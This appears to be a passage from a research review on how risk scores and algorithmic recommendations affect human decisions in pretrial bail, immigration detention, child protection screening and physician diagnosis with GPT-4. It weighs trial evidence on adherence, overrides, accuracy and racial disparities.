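Albright's explanation is that a recommendation partly shields the judge from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, she told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Her direct evidence is anecdotal and comes from outside Kentucky. For example, New York judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

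Stevenson and Doleac (2018) had already suggested that risk scores could give judges "political cover". Almost all state court judges in the United States must win re-election or reappointment. Voters may punish a judge for a crime by someone she released, but they may not notice when she jails someone harmless. Stevenson and Doleac also cite research in which judges pass harsher sentences as an election approaches, so judges seem to respond to pressure from voters.

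Several other explanations fit the Kentucky results too:

- Following the recommendation takes less effort. An override needed only a few words, but the whole decision took only a few minutes.
- Judges may accept that the legislature is entitled to set bail policy, and follow its recommendation out of duty.
- The recommendation may contain information that the label lacks. Judges heard "moderate" and never a probability, so a law recommending release for moderate-risk defendants could suggest that few of them misbehave. This explanation works less well for the misdemeanour defendants with a score of 0, about whom judges had least to learn.
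- Pretrial officers may have presented cases differently once the law favoured release. Court data record the decision but not the conversation.

Older research on sentencing has the same ambiguity. Albright cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who used calculation mistakes in sentencing guidelines to show that recommendations affect sentences even when they are wrong. A judge may follow a mistaken recommendation to protect herself from criticism or because she believes it.

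Virginia's experience is some evidence against blame as a general explanation. In 2002 the state adopted a tool that recommended alternatives to prison or jail for the least risky non-violent offenders. Virginia's legislature asked for the tool and also reappoints the judges, so following its recommendations should have been politically safe. Stevenson and Doleac found that the share of eligible offenders who received an alternative fell from 34% to 33%. A shortage of alternatives may explain some of this, but the share was low even in many populous counties.

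A more direct test would compare judges who face an election soon with judges who do not. If blame is the mechanism, the recommendation should affect the first group more. Explanations based on effort or duty do not predict this difference.

### Why fewer people left jail than the bail decisions suggest

The law's effect also weakened. A 2018 study by law professor Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016 (The Intercept, 2020). Stevenson said judges were "going back to their prior ways".

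The law still recommended leniency in those years, so it still formally protected judges from blame. The decline is easier to explain as a temporary response to a new and prominent law. But Kentucky switched to a different risk tool in 2013, so the later figures are not based on the same model as the earlier ones. Albright's estimates cover only the first two years.

The effect on detention was smaller from the start. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 37 percentage points. Within a couple of years, the release rate for these defendants was lower than before the reform.

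Lenient decisions can rise by 15 points while releases rise by only 4 because many defendants would have paid bail and left jail anyway. Judges could also revise bail for people still in jail after 24 hours. The two figures come from different analyses, so the gap between them is approximate, but the law clearly affected bail conditions more than it affected who stayed in jail.

The median judge also overrode the recommendation for about two-thirds of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, granting only 37% of them release without money bail. Some judges granted it to more than 70% and others to almost none. Despite these overrides, the law changed many bail decisions.

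### Removing a recommendation in immigration detention

The reverse change took place at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose officers use a risk tool when deciding whether to detain someone. Until 2017 the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. After that it never recommended release. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

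Part of the change involved supervisors, who became more likely to overrule an officer who ordered release against the tool's recommendation. This fits the idea that departing from a recommendation exposes an official to criticism. Supervisors may also have taken the change to the tool as a statement of agency policy and enforced it. In either case, studying only the officers would miss some of the tool's influence.

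The fall in releases is about as large, in relative terms, as the raw increase in Kentucky. But Albright points out that ICE also changed the tool's predictions when it removed the release recommendation. Either change could have reduced releases, so the fall does not measure the effect of the recommendation alone.

### The score and the recommendation together in Dane County

The randomised trial in Dane County provides better evidence of cause and effect than either of these studies. It ran for two and a half years. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county would print the Public Safety Assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. The published analyses of the trial use interim data from around 40% of its cases.

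The trial also cannot separate the effect of the predictions from that of the recommendation, because the judge saw the three risk scores (for missing court, new crime and new violent crime) and the recommendation together or not at all. Officials did not have to follow the recommendation, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

Comparing Dane County with Kentucky gives a rough idea of how much the recommendation alone might do. In Dane County, showing judges the whole package of score and recommendation changed about 19% of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it. Before the Kentucky law, judges declined lenient bail for 69% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Lenient bail later rose by 15 percentage points, which amounts to 22% of those decisions. So adding a recommendation to a score that most judges already used had about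 as much effect as introducing a score and recommendation together. The comparison is loose, since the 15 points are an upper estimate and the effect near Kentucky's cut-off was only 5% to 7% of disagreements. Still, it suggests that much of the Dane County package's influence could have come from the recommendation.

In a hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin, for example, the prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The official in charge called it "a close call" and ordered release without a deposit, in line with the assessment.

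The extra agreement in Dane County did not make decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would not have misbehaved, and releasing someone who did. The judge's error rate was about the same with and without the tool. They found that the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required unnecessary cash bail more often.

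They then gave the same inputs to Llama 3, a large language model from 2024, which chose between cash bail and release for each defendant. It too was harsher than the judge. This is weak evidence about what current models could do, but it shows that a more general model did not remove the problem when it had the same few facts.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) seems at first to contradict these results. It reports that 90% of judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

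Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so they test only how well each identifies risky defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the recommendation as the county issued it, including the county's choice of how much risk to tolerate. A tool can therefore rank defendants better than most judges and still produce poor recommendations if officials set the cut-off for cash bail too low. The cities, tools and judges also differ, so the cut-off may not explain the whole discrepancy between the two studies.

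### Which defendants' recommendations judges override

The same recommendation can influence judges more for some defendants than for others. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* quotes Stevenson on a 2019 finding that judges were more likely to ignore a release recommendation for Black defendants at moderate risk than for white ones. She said judges treated "moderate" as a sign of low risk in a white defendant and of higher risk in a Black defendant. If so, a recommendation that made no distinction by race would have widened the gap between the two groups.

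In Dane County, the assessment's effect differed most clearly between men and women. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report suggestive evidence that the assessment made the judge more lenient toward women at every level of risk and stricter toward men with high scores, without substantially changing racial differences. Women made up only about a fifth of the 1,891 cases in the later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

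Whether overrides help or harm a group depends partly on what the tool recommends. In Kentucky the recommendation was always lenient, so a judge who overrode it more often for Black defendants was denying them leniency. In Dane County the tool was often harsher than the judge, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it recommended cash bail needlessly, especially for non-white defendants. Some of those defendants avoided cash bail because the judge could override the tool.

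The number of overrides is also a poor guide to their quality. Angelova and colleagues found that the 10% of judges who outperformed the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, the less accurate judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay, none of which the algorithm used.

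## Child protection: similar risk scores at different points of a case

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect each year and investigate roughly half of them. In several counties, the staff who choose which families to investigate now see a risk score from 1 to 20. The models that produce these scores are very similar, but counties show the scores to different people at different points in a case, and a high score has automatic consequences only in some counties.

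### From a hotline call to a removal

A case usually begins when a teacher, doctor, police officer or relative calls a hotline. A hotline worker records the allegation as a referral. Screening staff then have a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator or close the referral. If they close it, the family may never learn that anyone called. Otherwise, an investigator visits the home, speaks to the child, the parents and people such as teachers, and typically has 60 days to reach a conclusion. The agency can then close the matter, open a case for services or, in the worst cases, seek to place the child in foster care.

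Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows a risk score to the hotline staff who screen neglect referrals. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions there before and after the county introduced the score in 2016. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where screening teams could look up a risk score for some families but not for others. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a western county where a software limitation kept the score out of afternoon meetings.

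Screening teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed each family before opening the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of these meetings in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports another randomised trial, this one in Northampton County, where the score went to supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny.

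| County | Who receives the score | When it arrives | What it triggers by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | Hotline screener | After a review of the allegation and records | An investigation, for the highest scores |
| Colorado trial county | Screening team | After hearing the allegation, before deliberating | Nothing |
| Western county | Leader of the screening team | During morning meetings only | Nothing |
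| Douglas | Screening team | After a first assessment | Nothing |
| Northampton | Supervisor | Alongside the standard case records | Nothing |

In Allegheny County and the Colorado trial county, investigators do not see the score. The model predicts whether the agency will remove the child from home, and an investigator who saw a high score might seek a removal more readily. The prediction would then seem accurate partly because the investigator had acted on it. Limiting the score to the screening stage reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because screening affects which children are investigated, and an agency is unlikely to remove a child it has not investigated.

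### What the scores read and what they leave out

The model in the Colorado trial estimates the chance that the agency will remove a child within two years of the referral. The Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand developed the model and fitted it to about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014. It uses several hundred inputs, including demographic details (but not race, ethnicity or disability) and some social services data. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. The chance of removal is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at a score of 20.

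When comparing a random child whom the agency later removed with a random child whom it did not, the model gives the removed child the higher risk score about 76% of the time. Haim and Vaithianathan report nearly the same figure for the model in their county, which also predicts removal within two years from historical records. Grimon and Mills report 72% for Allegheny's model. By this measure, the models differ little in capability, so capability is unlikely to explain large differences in their influence.

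The Colorado model has no access to the current allegation because the county does not upload the text of incoming calls to the state servers where the model runs. A child with no earlier contact may therefore score low even if the caller clearly describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Another child may score 20 because of a long family history, even if the caller describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

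Allegheny's model uses a wider set of records covering everyone named on the referral, including past referrals, court and jail records, the child's birth record and data from other county systems. Screeners can open the same records by hand, but there are hundreds of data elements and little time. So the score mostly saves staff the work of finding and weighing facts they could have looked up. Staff also get information from the call that the score doesn't include.

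The meaning of a high score also depends on what the model predicts. Allegheny's first model predicted both removal and a new referral. The county's human services department reports in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that the county later stopped predicting new referrals because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect.

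### A default for the highest scores in Allegheny County

Before August 2016, Allegheny's screeners could consult the county's records but had little guidance on how to use them, and the county could not check whether screeners had consulted them. Screeners now run the tool after reviewing the allegation and the family's history. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number. The referral is then investigated by default, and a supervisor must approve any decision to close it.

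A second notice advises closing the referral if the score is below 11 and no child is under 12. Screeners can override this one without approval, and it initially applied to only 4% of referrals. For most other families, the screener sees the score with no default decision. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every referral that alleges abuse as the state defines it, so the score does not affect those decisions.

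Rittenhouse and colleagues analyse 79,725 neglect referrals from 2010 to 2019. They use scores from a single version of the model for referrals made before and after the tool was introduced, so that the scores are comparable. The tool increased investigations mainly among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, as we would expect if the default mattered. Its effect on the gap between Black and white families was also largest at these scores and persisted for them, while the effect across all referrals weakened after the first year.

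The default is a plausible reason for this pattern, but the study does not isolate its effect. The referrals it applies to are also the ones the model rates as most dangerous, so staff might have investigated more of these families even if the county had shown them only a score of 19, without the default. The study groups scores into broad bands. Comparing referrals just above and just below the cut-off would come closer to measuring the default's own effect.

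Evidence on whether decisions improved is mixed. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), an independent evaluation, found that the tool and its associated policies may have slightly reduced accuracy on one measure. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), summarising the same evaluation, reports that slightly fewer children were "accurately" screened out and that the rate of investigations stopped falling.

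Rittenhouse and colleagues are more positive. They find that referrals that staff closed but that were followed by a removal within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of referrals for white families and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black families. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% for both groups. This is a before-and-after comparison, but a general trend probably does not explain the fall in these investigations, because such investigations rose over the same period among abuse referrals, which the tool did not affect.

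### When Allegheny displayed the wrong score

After Allegheny introduced the tool, the county discovered that some database queries were returning zeros by mistake. As a result, the model had scored some families as if they had no history of a certain kind when they did. Most displayed scores were still close to the correct ones, but some fell on the wrong side of the threshold for a mandatory investigation.

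De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared staff decisions on referrals where the displayed score had been correct with those where it had been wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The error had reduced the model's access to data, but staff still had the caller's account and could open the family's records themselves.

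Staff could have overridden wrong scores more often than correct ones without noticing the error. Suppose a screener without the tool would investigate 60% of the families who deserve a high-risk notice and 30% of those who do not. Suppose also that she follows the notice in half the cases she would otherwise have closed. She then investigates 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of families with a correct notice and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of those with a mistaken one, so she overrides 20% of the correct notices and 35% of the mistaken ones.

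In this example, the mistaken notices still more than double the investigation rate, from 30% to 65%. Access to other records therefore limits the damage from a wrong score but does not prevent it. It helps only as long as staff read those records and form their own view, which they might do less as they come to rely on the score.

In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng finds that the decisions of less experienced hotline staff align more closely with the scores than those of senior staff who had worked without the tool. Newer staff may have less knowledge to weigh against the score, or they may have learned the job with it. Senior staff also investigate far more referrals overall, so their lower alignment does not prove that they are better at recognising wrong scores.

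### A voluntary score that changed outcomes in Colorado

In the county Grimon and Mills studied, three or four teams of about five people met each weekday morning to screen new referrals. One member read the caller's account aloud. Someone, usually the supervisor, then looked up the family in the tool, and the team discussed the case until everyone agreed. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. The tool showed scores for a random half of households and withheld them for the rest. Households that were reported again kept their original assignment.

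Teams did not have to consult the score, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Children in the group where teams could see scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other group (0.034 fewer per child, against an average of 0.166). A wider index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 30%, and teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. In both groups, a child's score was almost unrelated to the chance of an investigation.

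A score can change which families a team investigates without making the team's decisions match the score more often. Suppose that 20 of 100 families have high scores and 80 have low ones. Without the score, the team investigates 6 of the 20 and 24 of the 80. With the score, it replaces 2 of the 6 with other high-scoring families and 3 of the 24 with other low-scoring families. This changes ten decisions, but the team still investigates 30% of each group. If adherence means investigating high-scoring families and closing low-scoring cases, it is 62% with or without the score.

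The trial's evidence for such swaps comes from the children's outcomes. When teams closed a referral, the child suffered less harm afterwards if the team had seen the score, by 0.06 standard deviations, though this result is only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries more often when the team had seen the score, an increase of 5 percentage points from 6% of investigated children. The injury result is especially useful because it comes from a different source than the hospital data, and the investigators had not seen the scores.

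These results don't show how many decisions changed. Grimon and Mills attribute the benefit to better choices about whom to investigate. If the score moved investigations from one tenth of the children to a different tenth, each swap would have to prevent an average of 0.034 / 0.1 = 0.34 injury admissions to account for the benefit. That is about twice the average total per child in the group without scores. Either teams changed a large share of their choices, or the children they newly investigated were in exceptional danger, or the true effect is smaller than 21%.

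Chance deserves some weight as an explanation. The injury result has a p-value of 0.068, so a true effect close to zero is compatible with the data. The wider index, which Grimon and Mills prefer, has a p-value of 0.046. Much of the improvement may also come from a few badly harmed children, since the tool reduced the number in the worst 1% by about 20. All six components of the index moved in the same direction, which makes chance less likely, but they overlap, so they are not six independent tests.

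### Did the score free attention for other information?

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a disorganised family history, so teams could spend more effort on information the model did not have, such as the new allegation and recent changes at home. They test this with the teams' notes. When the score was available, siblings or custody came up 4.1 percentage points more often, and words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", 4.3 points more often. A separate language model predicted from a note's topics whether the team had access to the score, but only slightly better than chance.

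These changes fit the account, but they are small and have other explanations. Grimon and Mills chose the word groups with their theory in mind. Teams may also write "prior" more often because they are discussing the score, which is based on family history. Meeting length did not change significantly. If the score saved time, teams must have used it within the same discussion, and the notes do not show how.

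Grimon and Mills also report that the benefits were concentrated in difficult referrals. Where the notes contained signs of uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear", the score reduced the harm index by about 0.10 standard deviations. It made practically no difference elsewhere. This pattern is consistent with the score relieving people who have too much to think about. But difficult referrals also involved more harm to begin with, so almost any improvement in screening would show up mainly there.

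The most serious rival explanation is that any number would have reminded teams to consider the family's history. Grimon and Mills cannot rule this out, but two details count against its simplest version. First, teams looked up families in the same tool whether or not it would show a score, so opening the tool cannot explain the difference. Second, the increase in words about time appeared among children in the top three fifths of scores, who had more history to discuss, which suggests that teams responded to the score's value.

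A direct test would add a third group whose teams receive a written reminder to check the family's history but no score. If those teams did as well as the teams that see the score, the county would hardly need the model. If they did worse, the model's information must matter. Until someone runs such a trial, the evidence that the whole arrangement helps is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of how it works.

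### When teams see the score late, or only in the morning

Douglas County's tool also used historical records to estimate a child's chance of removal within two years, but staff opened it only after their first assessment. Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 meetings about 207 referrals, some of which the county had randomly assigned to teams with access to the score. They found only two cases in which the score changed a team's decision. In both, the team had decided to close the referral and then saw a high score (16 and 20).

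If the score matched the team's decision, the team noted this and moved on. Team members found scores in the middle of the scale unhelpful. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a 12. When a score conflicted with their decision, they usually explained why it must be misleading. One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because child protection had already looked into the old concerns behind the score. Staff also knew who looked after the child on which days, whether a social worker was already visiting the family, and how far they trusted the caller.

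Some of these explanations were sound, because the model could not read the new report. Others were based on guesses. Team members tended to assume that parents' criminal records affected the score, but Douglas County's model did not use them. Staff need to know which of their information a system lacks. Otherwise, they may discount the score because of facts it already includes, or count the same fact twice.

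The transcripts record only stated changes of mind, so they would miss subtler effects. Teams often guessed a family's score before opening it, and expecting to see it could have affected their discussion. One team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision to close a referral "because of the score", a concern similar to the explanation that judges follow recommendations to avoid blame. Still, with only two changed decisions, the score is unlikely to have had a large direct influence in the months after the tool's introduction.

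In the western county, screening teams could see the score in morning meetings from December 2021, while afternoon teams continued without it. Haim and Vaithianathan report that access reduced investigations of low-risk referrals and shifted some families toward a less formal type of assessment. The effects were small and faded, even though teams consulted the score more often as time went on.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Haim and Vaithianathan start with about 130,000 observations, but their regressions on screening decisions use 6,845 to 22,792. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which needs data on morning and afternoon meetings from before the tool arrived. Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge in their limitations section that unreliable timestamps made this design impossible. After the tool's introduction, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals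 and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. A tool that slightly reduces investigations cannot have produced that gap, so the meetings must differ in other ways.

The regressions also give different results for which families the tool affected. Those based on whether a team used the score show fewer investigations at low and medium risk, while those based on whether the score was available show investigations rising at high risk, relative to very low risk. The second approach is less exposed to bias from teams choosing when to look, but it still cannot separate the tool's effect from other differences between mornings and afternoons.

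The effect could have faded because staff came to ignore the score, or because they learned what kinds of families score high and applied this in the afternoon too. People signed up for meetings according to their schedules, so the same worker could sit on both kinds of team. If staff carried over what they had learned, the difference between morning and afternoon would shrink while the tool's influence on the county as a whole stayed the same or grew.

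The tool displayed risk categories in colours from green to red, and the county did not tell teams what to do with any colour. Investigations were more common just above the boundary between orange and red than just below it. Most of the other boundaries had no such effect, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people can treat a red label as a recommendation.

### A score for supervisors in Northampton County

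Baron and colleagues randomised access to a risk score for 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who received the score arranged more services and foster care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Unlike in the Colorado trial, the extra attention went to children with high scores.

The score also reduced later reports of maltreatment. The added services and placements may have protected children, but some of the reduction could have occurred simply because children in foster care no longer live with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher would have reported. Hospital records, which the Colorado trial used, would be a more independent measure of harm.

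Supervisors may have used the score differently from screening teams because they were making a different decision. A screening team has just heard a new allegation and must decide whether it justifies a visit. A supervisor must decide how closely to watch a case, which depends partly on how the next months will go, and this is closer to what a risk score predicts. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the trial did not test it, because it did not vary the stage at which the score arrived.

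### How far position explains the differences

The closest comparison between two positions is between the Colorado trial and Douglas County. In the Colorado trial, teams saw the score before they deliberated, and children's outcomes improved. Staff in Douglas County saw it after they had formed a view, and they rarely changed their minds. People are often reluctant to abandon a decision they have just defended, so an earlier score could well have more influence.

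However, the two studies measured different things. In both counties, risk scores were practically unrelated to which families the teams investigated, and those figures alone would suggest that neither tool did much. Grimon and Mills found an effect because they could track children's hospital visits, while Eiermann and colleagues listened for teams revising a decision. A separate trial in Douglas County was too small to detect effects on children, as Grimon and Mills note, so the score may have helped there too.

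Staff preparation also differed. Workers in the Colorado trial practised with examples of misleading scores before it began. In Douglas County, everyone attended a three-hour training session, but some admitted they had not read the materials. The Colorado trial county had more workers, and its trial lasted 17 months, whereas the Douglas recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced.

Grimon and Mills also estimate what a default like Allegheny's would have added in their county. Among children with a score of 20 whose referrals teams closed, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the norm when the team had no score and 0.1 above it when the team did. Compulsory investigation would therefore have reached many badly harmed children if teams had worked without the score, but teams that could see it had already achieved most of that gain by using it voluntarily. This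 estimate relies on few children, and the difference between the two groups is only marginally significant.

The study also simulates letting the model decide alone, with the agency investigating the 30% of children who have the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favour the model, children did no better than when teams made the decisions and could see the score. The difference was not statistically significant, so this does not prove that teams with a score are better than the model alone. It does suggest that giving this model more formal power would not have helped much, because decisions would have relied less on what teams learned from the call.

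No study has compared two positions in the same county with the same model and staff. High scores led to more action in Allegheny and Northampton, but not in the Colorado trial. A default could explain the effect in Allegheny and Northampton, and the type of decision could explain the Colorado result, but so could differences in the counties' laws, caseloads or habits. Vaithianathan, who led the development of the Colorado model, is also an author of the Allegheny and western county studies. Most of these results have yet to be repeated by an entirely independent team.

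### Surveillance and racial disparities

An investigation can frighten a family even if it finds nothing, and about 37% of US children experience one before adulthood. Critics worry that risk scores extend surveillance of families, particularly poor ones. A household that uses public services leaves more records for a model to use than one that pays privately for the same help. The models also learn from past removals, so if agencies have removed some children too readily, the scores may reflect that.

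The Associated Press found racial disparities in which children Allegheny's tool flagged for mandatory neglect investigations. NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* summarises the report and county officials' response that social workers can override the tool. This is only partly reassuring, because a screener who disagrees with one of the highest scores must also persuade a supervisor.

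NCCPR (2019), a group that campaigns against needless removals, also objects that such models have "enormously high" false positive rates. Figures from the Colorado trial give this some support. At the top of the scale, 52% of children do not enter foster care within two years, and at a score of 15, 86% do not. But a false alarm at screening leads to an investigation, and a child may benefit from a visit even if it does not end in removal.

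Judging whether a score makes disparities worse requires comparing it with what staff did before. Before the tool, staff in Allegheny investigated referrals involving Black children about 11 percentage points more often than those involving white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues find that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, and by 6.0 points among referrals with the highest scores. They also estimate that it reduced the gap in removals by 1.7 points, or 48%, but this result is only marginally significant. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* gives larger reductions, including 73% for removals, but the figures in the 2026 journal article are the better guide.

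Other studies of the same county found no clear change in the gap, and none found that the tool widened it. The 2019 evaluation reported no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes across racial or ethnic groups. A later version of the display-error study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, concludes that the tool did not affect disparities compared with the period before it. These studies had less data from before and after the change than Rittenhouse and colleagues did, and an effect that is strongest among the highest scores is easy to miss in an average.

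The gap can narrow without any fall in the number of Black families investigated. NCCPR accepts that the gap in Allegheny narrowed but calls the way it happened the "worst possible". The estimates by Rittenhouse and colleagues imply that investigations of high-scoring white families rose, which accounts for at least part of the narrowing among high-scoring families. Whether someone welcomes that rise will depend on whether they think the county was missing endangered white children or already investigating too many families.

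In the Colorado trial, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children in the lower half of the risk range than other children with similar scores. With the score, the difference almost disappeared. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because only about 170 of the children in the trial were Black and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in Northampton.

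A model's position also affects how much bias it introduces. Grimon and Mills calculate that if their model had decided alone, the county would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without it. The extra investigations would not have reduced harm to these children more than teams did with the score. Fogliato and colleagues likewise find that disparities in Allegheny were substantially smaller when staff decided with the tool than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone.

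## Diagnosis trials: the model answers before or after the physician

Child protection teams seem to use a risk score more when they see it before they deliberate, but the evidence comes from counties that measured different things. Medical researchers have tested the effect of order more directly by randomly assigning physicians to read a model's diagnosis before or after making their own.

### A capable model that barely helped physicians

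An unexpected result led to the largest of these experiments. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so the model could not have learned them in training.

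For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. Graders scored each answer out of 19 points without knowing where it came from.

Physicians' median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, had a median of 92%.

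In the chatbot group, every physician whose transcripts survive used the chatbot. They had no training in using it and decided for themselves what to ask. The chatbot may have changed many of their answers, some for the better and some for the worse. But they cannot have adopted its best answers very often, or their scores would have been much closer to 92%.

### One system, two orders of work

A partly overlapping team then used the same six cases to test a more structured way of working (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). They wrote detailed instructions that turned GPT-4 into a diagnostic partner without retraining it. They recruited 70 clinicians and analysed 254 cases.

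In the model-first group (27 clinicians, 108 cases), clinicians pasted the case into the system and read its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers. In the model-second group (43 clinicians, 146 cases), they first wrote a full set of answers using ordinary resources such as Google or medical reference sites, then pasted in the case and their answers. The system gave its own analysis, followed by a table with a comparison of the two sets of diagnoses and criticisms of each one. The clinicians then kept or revised their answers.

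| Arrangement | Average score | Gain over ordinary resources (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resources | 75% | – |
| Model second | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Model first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| Model alone | 87% | not reported |

The difference between the two orders was 3.0 points in favour of the model going first, with an interval of −1.7 to 7.6, so it was not statistically significant. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily miss one of 3.

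The model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, but the groups scored practically the same on the rest of the answers. The final diagnosis and next steps matter most to a patient, but they make up only 4 of the 19 marks. This 8.9-point advantage therefore adds only 8.9 × 4/19 = 1.9 points to the overall score and is largely hidden in the overall comparison.

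The 8.9-point result is less certain than its interval suggests. It was a secondary outcome, and the test treated the cases as independent, although each physician contributed about four of them. The researchers also assigned whole sessions of up to five people to one order or the other, which makes chance differences between the groups more likely. Besides the order, the groups differed in how they got the comparison table, which appeared automatically when the model went second but was optional when it went first.

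The model-second group also provides a direct estimate of the model's influence, because each clinician answered before and after seeing its output. The score for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12, so answers changed in at least 64 cases (44%). The true share is probably higher, since an answer can change without changing the score. However, some clinicians might have revised their answers on a second look even without the model.

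### What the 75% and 90% figures measure

The trial had no separate group that used only ordinary resources. The 75% is the average score of the model-second group's first answers. That group's 6.8-point gain is therefore measured against its own earlier answers, and it includes whatever the physicians would have gained by reviewing their work without the model. A third group that did only that would have shown how much of the gain came from review alone.

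The model-first gain of 9.9 points does not have this problem, because it compares two randomly assigned groups after each had answered once. It could still be too high if the model-second group put less effort into their first answers because they knew they could revise them. The 2024 trial's results are somewhat reassuring, since its physicians could not revise their answers later, and those without the chatbot had a median score of 74% on the same cases.

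The abstract lists the model's median score, 89.5% rounded to 90%, beside the physicians' average scores. The model's average, given in the results section, was 87%. The model-first group was therefore 2 points behind the model alone when averages are compared, not 5 points as the abstract's figures suggest.

This gap was not statistically significant, but the model's score is based on only 30 answers, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The graders also counted only the first three of the model's seven next steps, although nobody had told the model to put its best ones first. With a better-ordered list, the model alone might have scored higher.

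### Did the workflow cause the improvement since 2024?

Everett and colleagues argue that the clinicians' gains are due to adapting the model for collaboration, "not to improvements in base model capability". *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same trial, makes the weaker claim that tailoring a system can bring gains "even when base model capabilities remain comparable".

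There is fairly good evidence that the model did not become more capable between the two trials. Both used the same cases and marking scheme, and the model alone had a median score of 92% in the first and 89.5% in the second. But these scores were close to the maximum, and researchers had carefully written the prompts behind them. An updated GPT-4 could have been better at answering a hurried physician's questions without scoring any higher on this test.

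Even if capability did not change, the improvement could have causes other than the workflow. Physicians in the later trial had more experience with AI tools. 39% used them at least weekly, compared with 16% in the 2024 trial. Everett and colleagues acknowledge a difference in experience, but they report that 32% of physicians in the 2024 trial were first-time users, whereas Goh and colleagues' table shows that 16% had never used a language model and 12% had used one once. In that trial, physicians who used language models more than monthly gained 5 points from the chatbot and the others gained nothing, but the groups were too small for this to be more than a hint.

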